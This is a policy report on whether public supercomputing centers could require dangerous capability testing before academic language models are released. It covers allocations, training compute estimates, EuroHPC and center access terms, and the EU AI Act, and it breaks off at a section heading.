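# Public supercomputing centers and the testing of academic AI models before release

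## What public supercomputing centers are and what they have trained

A public supercomputing center is a publicly funded facility that runs a large shared computer and gives outside researchers time on it. For decades the usual users were climate scientists, physicists and chemists. In recent years they have been joined by groups that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Some of the largest noncommercial models were trained on Jean Zay in France, Alps in Switzerland and similar machines. A group that wants time applies for an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time for one project over a set period. In return it accepts the access terms, which are the rules, call documents and user agreements that come with the award.

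The teams usually publish the result as an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Once a team has published them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, and the team cannot recall the copies. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) point out that further training after release can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests.

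Dangerous capability testing checks whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. A center could require it through a testing condition, a clause in the access terms under which anyone who trains a model on the machine must have it tested before release. How much a testing condition could cover depends on who controls the machines and what models can be trained on them.

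### Who owns and runs the machines

Public supercomputers are often owned by one body and run by another. LUMI, in Finland, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. CSC, Finland's IT center for science, hosts it with a consortium, according to the acknowledgements in *MiniLingua* (2025), a paper on a small language model that used LUMI. The funding also comes from more than one source. The EU and Germany are each paying half of the 500 million euros for developing and running JUPITER, at the Jülich center in western Germany, over several years, according to TRT World's *Germany launches Europe's fastest supercomputer to rival US and China in AI*. EuroHPC and six countries are funding LUMI-AI, a 388 million euro machine on order for Finland, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe has ordered a €388M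 AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*.

In France, IDRIS, a computing center of the national research agency CNRS, runs the Jean Zay supercomputer, while a separate public body called GENCI awards time on it. In the United States, the NAIRR pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, matches researchers with computing time contributed by federal agencies and companies rather than relying on one central machine.

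The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of the university ETH Zurich, operates Alps. CSCS also leads the Apertus project together with ETH Zurich and a second university, EPFL, so the center is one of the developers.

A single project can be accountable to several of these bodies at once. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models on fully synthetic text, was supported by computing time from EuroHPC on MareNostrum 5, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center hosts, and from GENCI at IDRIS. A testing condition in one of those awards would not automatically apply to work done under the other.

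### How a group gets time

Centers measure allocations for AI training in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip used for most AI training, so a thousand processors running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* describe the usual way to get supercomputer time in Europe, which is through the AI Factories that EuroHPC is building up around its machines suited to AI. Applicants respond to a call through an online form, and reviewers judge each application against that call's conditions. Two of the three access modes, Playground and Fast Lane, take applications continuously, while Large Scale has two cut-off dates a month. One call is for industry, and another is for science and collaborative EU projects. The time is free, and users generally commit to acknowledging the machine, helping with dissemination events and filing a report at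 the end.

The biggest awards tend to come through competitions. In the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups won 8 million computing hours to share over twelve months on LUMI and the Italian machine Leonardo, according to LUMI. A successor competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, opened on 13 February 2026 and will fund only one project (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

A national program can also reserve part of a machine. For Apertus 1.5, a flexible reservation on Alps grew from about 150 to about 600 nodes, each with four processors. Xu and colleagues put the project's total allocation at 9 million GPU-hours, of which the logged production runs of the main training used roughly 2 million. That 2 million excludes later training stages, evaluation, side experiments and idle time, which a large project's allocation must also cover.

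Some users are companies. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, trained a model called Olala mini on JUPITER, Jean Zay and the Luxembourg machine MeluXina, using public computing time worth about 7 million euros, according to Alliancy's *OVHcloud entraîne Olala mini, son premier LLM maison*. Another company, Dragon LLM, received access to Leonardo and JUPITER, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. A testing condition written for universities would also apply to companies like these unless the center exempted them.

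### The main models

The table lists the main language models trained on these machines, in order of release. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The last column contains estimates, made using the method described below.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | Release | License | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
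| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | July 2022 | BigScience RAIL, with limits on use | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Poro 34B | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2024 | Apache 2.0 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku, Japan | 13 billion | 380 billion | May 2024 | Its own terms of use | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| Apertus 70B | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
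| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22 billion | over 4 trillion | by February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion, then 2 trillion more | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo, Italy | 9 billion | about 10 trillion | 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Olala mini | JUPITER, MeluXina, Jean Zay | 7 billion, 1 billion active | – | late 2026 | Apache 2.0 | – |

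BLOOM came from BigScience, an international research collaboration, and Fugaku-LLM came from a group of Japanese universities, companies and the research institute RIKEN. Unlike the other machines, Fugaku runs on general-purpose processors and has no GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Jaggi, Bosselut and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus as the first achievement of its kind for academia at 70 billion parameters.

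The later European models are smaller, and several are meant to cover languages that commercial developers neglect. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others; the token count in the table comes from the project's site, EuroLLM. Prelude is the first model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. It was trained on text in 35 languages, using 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists a larger run, at 32 billion parameters, among the project's stages.

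Most rows list the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify a model, commercially or not. BLOOM's license forbids certain uses, although anyone who has the weights is still able to use them in those ways.

### Estimating training compute

Neither parameters nor tokens alone give the size of a training run. The usual measure is the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a simple rule estimates it:

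training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training. Reading the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change after the prediction takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller operations, including those that relate each token to the ones before it, which increase with the length of the text.

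For BLOOM, the estimate is 6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens, or about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For Apertus 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, it is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports the developers' more detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24, so the estimate is within about 7 percent. The further 2 trillion tokens for version 1.5 bring the estimate to about 7.1 × 10^24.

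The models rank differently by training computation than by parameter count. Prelude has about a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but took more computing to train because it saw some 27 times as many tokens. A rule for centers that applied only above, say, 100 billion parameters would have covered BLOOM but not Apertus, which took some 18 times as much computing to train.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should use the number of active parameters, because these models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Olala mini has 7 billion parameters but activates only 1 billion, so using the total would greatly overstate the compute needed to train it.

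Commercial models are trained with far more computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is around 70 times as much as Apertus 1.5 and 1,300 times as much as BLOOM. This is an outside estimate because xAI has not published a full account of the training, but the gap would still be very wide if the estimate were off by a factor of two or three.

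### What one machine could reach

Alps is a good test of whether the gap is a matter of choice or capacity, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe its hardware in detail. It has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors, each with a nominal peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 operations) per second. No real training run comes close to this peak. Xu and colleagues measured 20 to 33 percent of the peak while training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5. The first Apertus run used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP over about 6 million GPU-hours, which works out to 31 or 32 percent. Thirty percent is therefore a fair assumption for a run in progress.

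All the processors together would then deliver

10,752 × 0.30 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, Alps would need about 36 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. It would need about five years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

Both figures are optimistic. Xu and colleagues found that restarts, saving and loading, and stalls before failures cut the effective rate for the 70-billion-parameter model by roughly another 30 percent, which would lengthen the 36 days to about 52. Projects also rarely get all of Alps for long. For about two weeks in the middle of the Apertus 1.5 campaign, another user needed the entire machine, and training ran only at night and on weekends. The first Apertus run used at most 4,096 processors. At 30 percent of their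 peak speed, that many processors would take about 95 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and about 13 years to reach the Grok 4 figure.

So a public center could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP if it gave the run priority, but not one at the scale of the leading companies. This also holds for JUPITER, a faster machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Under the same assumptions, the whole machine would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over two weeks but would need more than two years to reach 5 × 10^26.

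In June 2026, EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The computing time it was awarded may produce the first model from a public award to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations in training. At the launch, the Commission called for a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. If all 400 billion were active, training would cross 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, far fewer than Apertus was trained on. A mixture-of-experts design, which the call encourages, would activate only some of the parameters for each token and could keep the total well below 10^25.

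The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. That share of JUPITER alone would be about 600 chips, enough for about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and EuroHPC's other machines would add more. Domyn also has 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips of its own. So the project could plausibly reach 10^25 FLOP, but part of the training might happen outside any public center.

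### What "frontier-scale" can mean here

An academic frontier-scale model is one of the largest that noncommercial groups have trained, not one that matches the best commercial models. Imanol Schlag, one of the Apertus team's leaders, says in the release announcement from CSCS (2026) that the project is not about competing with the frontier models of private companies. In the figures above, only the two Apertus 70B models come anywhere near 10^25 FLOP. The other models in the table with estimates used about a twentieth of that or less.

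Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and it becomes less reliable over time as better data and methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* reports that Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's chief executive, says the cost of training has fallen by a factor of 20 in three years. He was launching a product at the time, so his figure needs some caution, but few people in the field would dispute that the cost is falling.

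A group can also start from weights that someone else has trained, in which case the FLOP used on the public machine are a poor measure of the finished model's total training compute. Training Apertus 1.5 70B on an additional 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a center that counted only this new training would have recorded one-eighth of the model's total.

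## What the access terms require today

A team that wins time on a European public supercomputer already accepts limits on how it may use the results. Under EuroHPC JU's 2024 call for AI and data-intensive projects, which covered LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, applicants promised not to use their results for military purposes, in addition to the usual final report and acknowledgement. The call did not require teams to test trained models for dangerous capabilities, and it set no rules on when or how they could release them.

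A testing duty could still have existed outside the call document, which was a summary that EuroHPC published alongside a longer Access Policy and terms of reference. The center that runs a machine can also add its own terms, and the agreement for a particular project can include others. But EuroHPC would be unlikely to leave such a large duty out of a summary that gives the exact wording of the acknowledgement.

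The finding also applies only to EuroHPC. Other bodies set the terms for Jean Zay, Alps, Fugaku and the NAIRR pilot, and EuroHPC's documents don't show whether any of those terms include a testing clause. This is a serious limitation because BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay and both versions of Apertus were trained on Alps.

### Three sets of European terms

*Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) sets out the PetaSC consortium's detailed terms for users of Discoverer, the EuroHPC machine it operates in Sofia. None of the main models in the previous section came from Discoverer, but its terms also bind people who got their time through EuroHPC, so they show what a host can add to EuroHPC's own terms.

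EuroHPC also plans to buy time on much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, that companies will build and run. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets requirements for bidders, including rules on whom they may give access to. The table compares the three documents.

| | AI call of 2024 | Discoverer policy of June 2026 | Gigafactory tender of July 2026 |
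|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Applicants for EuroHPC time | Everyone with an account on the machine | Companies that build and run a site |
| Check before access | Paperwork, technical feasibility, then two outside experts | Acceptance of the policy before login details arrive | Screening of all requests for access |
| Military use | No military use of the results | No weapons or military work | Dual-use work allowed, with extra security |
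| Ethics and AI rules | No separate criterion | Research ethics rules, including the home institution's ethics review | Compliance with the AI Act and data protection law |
| Country checks | Organization in the EU or an associated country | No access for embargoed people, organizations or countries | Prior approval for users from outside the EU who raise security concerns |
| Publishing and reporting | Final report within three months, acknowledgement in publications | Publication of results from noncommercial projects, plus reports | Regular monitoring of the types of user by a public oversight body |
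| Consequences of a breach | Possible loss of future access for a missing final report | Graduated sanctions, with appeals | Further access checks that the oversight body can suggest |
| Testing or release of a trained model | None in the call document | Risk management where the AI Act applies | None in the security and access requirements |

### How projects get through review

Under the 2024 call, EuroHPC's peer-review office first checked the paperwork. The center that would host the project then judged whether the work was technically feasible, and could reject it. Two independent experts scored the remaining applications from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria: excellence; innovation and impact; and the quality and efficiency of the work plan. A project needed at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total. None of these criteria concerned harm that a finished model might do.

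University groups now apply through a newer call, which keeps the same three headings. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) describes a focus on "ethical" AI, including large language models, but does not score ethics separately. An expert who worried that a model could be misused could perhaps give the project a lower score under innovation and impact, but the call page gives experts no particular reason to look for that risk.

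A center that wanted to make testing a condition of access could begin by asking applicants whether they plan to release a model and how they will test it. The 2024 call already required every applicant to submit a document on the project's scope and plan, so these questions would fit there.

Scoring the answer would be less reliable, because experts don't evaluate some projects. EuroHPC passes applications from EU-funded research projects without further evaluation and gives them priority, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a slide presentation on the rules. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council's accelerator program get the same treatment. Companies that need small or medium amounts of computing time receive it first come, first served. A testing requirement that was only a scoring criterion would miss projects in all of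 these groups. EuroHPC would cover them if it made testing an obligation for every project that accepts an award, as the final report already is.

Even then it would cover only part of each machine. According to the same presentation, the industry track can use at most 30 percent of EuroHPC's access time and the science track at most 25 percent. EuroHPC manages between 35 and 50 percent of the capacity of its older machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. If it spread the AI tracks evenly across its machines, they would take up at most 27.5 percent of a machine on which it manages half the time. Host countries generally allot the time that EuroHPC does not. EuroHPC's calls for conventional supercomputing use another part of its share, and the largest of these give projects a full year, compared with six months in the AI call for science.

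Even if EuroHPC required testing in its AI calls, a team could still train a large model on the same hardware through a national call without meeting that requirement. To prevent this, either the center would have to require testing in its own terms, which everyone with an account must accept, or the host country would have to adopt matching rules.

### The ban on military use

Of these terms, the ban on military use comes closest to a testing condition, because it covers a project's results as well as the computing. Slides from ENCCS (2021), Sweden's national competence center for supercomputing, already described a EuroHPC rule that let companies buy time only for civilian applications and excluded countries and people under an EU embargo.

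Discoverer's version is stricter than the one in the 2024 call. Users may not design, develop or analyze weapons or military systems, or work on dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses) meant for a military customer. When they join, commercial customers must also certify that their use is civilian.

A ban on military use works better for a simulation than for an open-weight model, because a team can obey the ban itself and still publish weights that an army downloads. A requirement to test before release would be easier to comply with and to check, because the team controls every step. The center would only need to know whether the team ran the tests and when it published the model.

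Discoverer's rules could also interfere with the tests. The ban on analyzing weapons, read literally, might cover asking a model about nerve agents or explosives. The policy also forbids port scanning, trying to gain extra privileges on a system and deploying malware, all of which can be part of testing a model's hacking skills. The operator might well accept a contained safety test, but a center that required one would need to write an exception or have the team run the test elsewhere.

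### Checks on users and on the machine

Most of the other checks concern who the users are and how they treat the computer. Eligibility in the 2024 call depended on where an organization was established and whether it had an employment contract with the lead researcher. The researcher's nationality was not a condition. For machines it acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists eligible countries well beyond the EU, including Israel, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. For later machines, applicants must come from the EU or from a country associated with Digital Europe or Horizon Europe, two EU funding programs.

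Discoverer refuses access to people and organizations under EU embargoes or sanctions, and its policy has a section on export-controlled technology and data. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to certain countries or buyers. A center that runs such checks already has someone who considers whether a project could help a hostile user. That person could also take on a question about model release, although judging a model's capabilities requires very different expertise from checking a name against a sanctions list.

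The security rules mostly protect the machine from its users. *User responsibilities* (2024), from CINECA, the center that runs Leonardo, obliges users to keep antivirus software up to date and to remove malicious software from the system at once. The French atomic energy commission's rules for its TGCC computing center (CEA, 2025) make users responsible for everything done with their accounts and require them to lock their workstations when they step away. Good account security would help prevent the theft of unreleased weights, but it makes no difference once the team has published them.

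One clause in the Discoverer policy deals with AI directly. It requires users to carry out "appropriate risk management and documentation" where the EU AI Act places obligations on their work. This makes a breach of the Act a breach of the access terms as well, so the center could respond without waiting for a regulator. The clause adds no testing duty of its own, and its reach depends on which academic models the Act covers, a separate legal question.

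This clause would be the easiest of the terms considered here to extend. The operator could state that appropriate risk management includes dangerous capability testing before release. But it would have to drop the opening condition and set its own threshold to cover models outside the Act.

The policy also requires users to follow their home institution's ethics review. A center could rely on that review to judge a model instead of hiring staff to do it. But the quality of the reviews would vary between universities, and a company might have no ethics board.

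### What the duties to publish cover

Public centers exist largely to support open research, and their terms reflect that. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* opens the machines to any European organization that does open science, which means making its results openly available. Noncommercial users of Discoverer must publish their results within a set time. In the United States, the ACCESS program gives researchers time on publicly funded machines for open research that they intend to publish. Its rules are separate from those of the NAIRR pilot.

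How far these duties conflict with a testing condition depends on what counts as a result. If a paper is enough, a team can publish a full description of its model and withhold the weights until testing is complete without breaching its obligation. If the weights count as a result, a center that told the team to withhold them would contradict its own terms. Neither the EuroHPC page nor the Discoverer policy specifies what counts as a result for an AI model. The current wording is adequate for a climate simulation, whose output is unlikely to be misused, but a center that introduced a testing condition would need to define results more precisely.

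Grants can be more explicit. A Horizon Europe funding topic, reproduced by Ideal-ist, calls for foundation models that scientists can use as open models, with source code and, where possible, training data. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to particular tasks. This condition is in the grant but not in the terms for computing time. EuroHPC's science track admits EU-funded research projects without further evaluation, so a team could arrive with an obligation to release its model that no reviewer at the computing center had considered.

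A rule that required only testing and a report would be compatible with the duty to publish, because a team can test a model and then release it. The two would conflict if the center could block the release, or if testing took so long that the team missed a deadline in its grant. For EU-funded projects, the simplest solution would be for the European Commission to put the same testing requirement in the grant agreement, so that the team could comply with both contracts.

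Teams could include test results in the final report, but under the 2024 call it was due within three months of the end of the project, by which time a team might already have released its model. EuroHPC could also publish the report a year after the allocation ended. Publishing a summary of the tests would be fine, but detailed results might include working instructions for causing harm. EuroHPC would need an earlier deadline for the test report and a way to keep parts of it confidential.

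### What happens when a team breaks the terms

Centers have strong powers over a project that is still running. ACCESS lets three parties regulate, suspend or terminate a user's access: the organization that granted it, the head of the project and the center that provides the machine. CINECA's clause on software that endangers its system allows it to suspend access. On Discoverer, all work must match the approved proposal, and a team needs written permission for any important change to the plan. The team also may not misrepresent the project's purpose or expected results.

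The rule on departures from the plan could matter for AI projects, which often grow. A group might be granted computing time to build a translation model and later decide to train a much larger general one. On Discoverer, the group would need the operator's approval for that change, and the operator could then ask about testing. The rule would not apply to a model that stays within its original plan but turns out more capable than expected.

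Suspension is much less useful after training, because once a team has copied the weights to its own computers, it can release them without the center's help. The center's remaining leverage is over the team's next application. Under the 2024 call, failing to submit the final report could disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group. Discoverer's policy has a section on recording misuse and taking it into account in future allocations.

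A similar penalty for breaking a testing condition would probably work on a university group that needs supercomputer time every year. It would matter less to a start-up that had already trained the one model it needed, or to a team with access to other machines. It would also share a weakness of the penalty for missing reports, which holds every member of a group responsible for a decision that its leaders may have made alone.

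A testing condition would also have to last longer than the allocation, because models often come out months after training finishes and a team could otherwise avoid the condition by waiting until its account closed. Discoverer's policy applies until the operator has withdrawn all of a user's access and the data storage period has ended, but some duties, including acknowledgement in publications, continue after that, and a testing condition would need to be among them.

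### Who can change the terms

EuroHPC's Governing Board decides on the main European documents. Its members are the European Commission, the participating countries and three private associations. When EU governments agreed their position on AI supercomputers in May 2024, they called on the Board to define special access conditions for these machines, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

The Access Policy has changed often. A EuroHPC JU call page (2025) lists a third amendment, dated July 2024, and EuroCC's *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem* (2025) reports another update in April 2025, when EuroHPC introduced new ways to apply. These changes opened the machines to more users, which is politically easier than adding a burden, but they show that the policy can change during a machine's lifetime.

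The Board could also act through hosting agreements and individual awards. EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, a list of its official publications, includes a decision approving template hosting agreements for the new AI supercomputers. A hosting agreement is the contract between EuroHPC and the center that runs a machine for it, so it could oblige the center to collect test reports. The list also includes decisions in which the Board approved the projects selected under the Regular and Extreme Scale calls, two of EuroHPC's main calls for conventional supercomputing. For an exceptionally large model, the Board could in principle attach a testing condition to a single award without changing the general policy.

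An individual center may not have to wait for the Board. Discoverer's policy applies to EuroHPC users alongside the rules they accepted when they applied. If these documents conflict, according to Kolev, the project agreement comes first, followed by the acceptable use policy and then the operating rules, unless the law requires otherwise. A testing clause in a project agreement would therefore override the acceptable use policy's general duty to publish. However, a promise of immediate open release in a project agreement would also override a testing clause in the center's general rules.

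Changing the EuroHPC Regulation, the law behind all of these documents, would be much slower because it requires a decision by EU governments in the Council. They have amended it twice, in 2024 to create the AI Factories and in January 2026 for the gigafactories. A testing condition in the regulation would bind every EuroHPC machine and be hard for a later Board to remove. But EuroHPC already bars military use of results through its call documents, and a testing condition could start there too.

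### The gigafactory tender

EuroHPC's next large set of access rules will come with the gigafactories. Its 28 July 2026 tender covers seven projects. Measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, the four medium-scale projects must each start with at least 25,000 advanced AI chips and grow to 75,000, and the three larger ones must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Even the smallest site would open at about the size of JUPITER, the program's most powerful existing machine.

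These sites would remove much of the hardware limit on what a public center can train. At 30 percent of peak speed, the assumption used earlier for Alps, 75,000 chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over five days and reach the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about 260 days. Public users will get only part of that capacity. The EU will pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries will pay at least as much. If computing time were divided in proportion to funding, the public share would be about a third, roughly equal to another JUPITER at each full-size site. Under the tender, the operator must try to provide one undivided block of time if a public buyer needs it to train a large foundation model.

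The tender's security and access requirements are stricter than those in EuroHPC's earlier calls, but none of them requires testing a trained model before release. Operators must screen access requests for every part of the site, including any part that a cloud company rents and resells, and the cloud company cannot opt out through its own contracts. If an agreement with a customer from outside the EU might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests, the operator needs prior approval from a Public Governance Body. This body will also monitor what types of user each site admits and can suggest further measures to make sure operators follow the access rules.

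The published tender opens the sites to users from around the world, subject to screening. Six weeks earlier, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), labeled preliminary and non-binding, would have allowed only users from "like-minded" countries, defined in the same way as for the companies bidding to build the sites. Screening now matters more because the operator can no longer rely mainly on a list of countries to decide who gets access.

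These rules are mainly meant to prevent foreign control. In its summary of changes to the underlying regulation, the Council of the EU describes stronger safeguards when companies from non-participating countries want to join a gigafactory consortium, to protect the EU's security and autonomy. This kind of screening would find no problem with a European university that planned to publish a highly capable model, even though the weights would then be available to everyone, including users the screening had turned away.

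The tender also departs from the earlier ban on military use. Gigafactories may host dual-use work, such as defense-related research, if the operator adds security measures. EuroHPC could still restrict its own users to civilian work through the terms of its calls, but it cannot assume that the civilian-use clause, the best existing model for a testing condition, will apply across these sites.

Operators must comply with the AI Act, and they may sell services that include safety filters for AI models and tools for auditing a system's compliance with it. A testing service would fit among these. The public authorities are buying managed services as well as computing time, so they could ask operators to include testing. If a center offered testing on the same machine, academic teams would not have to move a large model to an outside laboratory before release.

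The best time to add a testing requirement would be before the winning consortia sign their framework contracts, the long-term agreements that govern each site. EuroHPC will have another opportunity when it negotiates the second-phase contracts. In that phase, the EU could contribute up to a further 400 million euros to each medium-scale project and 800 million to each large one. That money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. By then the first sites may already be training models, since each operator must begin service within 18 months of signing its first contracts.

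## Whether the law already requires these models to be tested

In the EU, the United States, Switzerland and Japan, a university can generally release a language model of the size universities train today without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such tests, because it obliges developers to evaluate models that carry systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. But even the largest academic models were trained with less compute than the threshold at which the Act presumes that risk. A testing requirement from a supercomputing center would therefore be a new duty for the developers of almost every academic model trained so far.

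### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's rules for language models apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into their own products. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as an indicator. A model that generates language usually qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. By the estimates given earlier, BLOOM, Poro, EuroLLM-22B, Prelude and both Apertus 70B models exceed this threshold, while Fugaku-LLM is below it.

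The Commission considered academic models when it set this figure. Its working paper had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure in the final guidelines because the example models below 10^23 came from noncommercial research groups, and it did not consider them typical of what the Act should cover. The change excluded small university models, but not most models trained on large public machines.

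The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In a consortium, this is usually the coordinator. A center that only supplies computing time is not a provider, so the Act does not require it to check what its users release. CSCS's position is less certain because it helps lead Apertus.

### When the research exemption ends

The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until someone places them on the market. Releasing an open-weight model normally counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example, and this applies even if the download is free.

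A university could dispute this. The Act refers to supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and a free release by a publicly funded group might not count as one. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. But most of the models in the earlier table have licenses that allow commercial use, and Xu and colleagues describe Apertus as a foundation for products and services, so it would be hard to argue that such models exist only for research.

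A research-only license would strengthen the argument, but the team would lose the Act's concessions for open-source models, because the Commission does not accept such a license as open source. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper on the Act's exceptions, argues that the law often does not account for how AI researchers work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The answer matters little for testing models below 10^25 FLOP, though, because even a university that counts as a provider would have no duty to test them.

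### What open-source developers must do

The table shows how a provider's duties depend on the license and on whether the model carries systemic risk. It follows the guidelines and the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Adversarial testing means trying to make a model behave harmfully.

| Duty | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Other model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
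|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities, including test results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
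| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

A provider that lost the open-source concessions would have to document its testing and the results, but the Act would not require it to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

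To qualify for the concessions, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The license must let people use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. Safety restrictions like those in BLOOM's license are acceptable if proportionate to the risk. The guidelines treat collecting personal data as payment unless it is strictly for the model's security. It is therefore unclear whether Apertus 1.5 qualifies, because its download page asks for contact details, which the team also uses to send updates to people who deploy the model.

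The Apertus team publishes two documents prepared for the EU rules, including the summary of training data that the Act requires even from open-source providers. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the summary C for transparency and C+ for usefulness. In the summary, the team said it had used web crawlers but did not explain how.

The other document covers transparency and copyright and relates to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Xu and colleagues say that they publish it voluntarily and that they do not claim in either document to have met any obligation. The team also tests its models before release, but the documents are not evidence that the law required the testing.

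### The systemic-risk presumption

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. All the duties in the table's last column then apply, whatever the license. Under the guidelines, the provider should assess risks throughout the model's life, and more thoroughly before key decisions, which would surely include publishing the weights.

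Some duties under the EU AI Act begin before training. A provider should estimate the total compute before the main training run and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act, developers can know this early because they allocate computing time in advance. An award of enough computing time at a public center to reach the threshold could therefore start the two-week notification period. This may soon matter for the EUROPA consortium, depending on the design of its model.

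Exceeding the compute threshold would not guarantee testing, however. The provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission will consider the model's test scores and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. An academic model trained with, say, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a fairly good case, since xAI used an estimated 45 times as much to train Grok 4. The duties continue while the Commission decides, but end if it accepts the argument. The argument depends on how the model compares with others, and a model well behind the best commercial systems could still help someone make a weapon.

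The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is unlikely for today's academic models. Designation could also come too late, because the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider, which may be after release.

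The threshold may change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. If the Commission raised the threshold to keep up with commercial models, academic models would fall even further below the level at which testing is required.

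### How close Apertus is to the line

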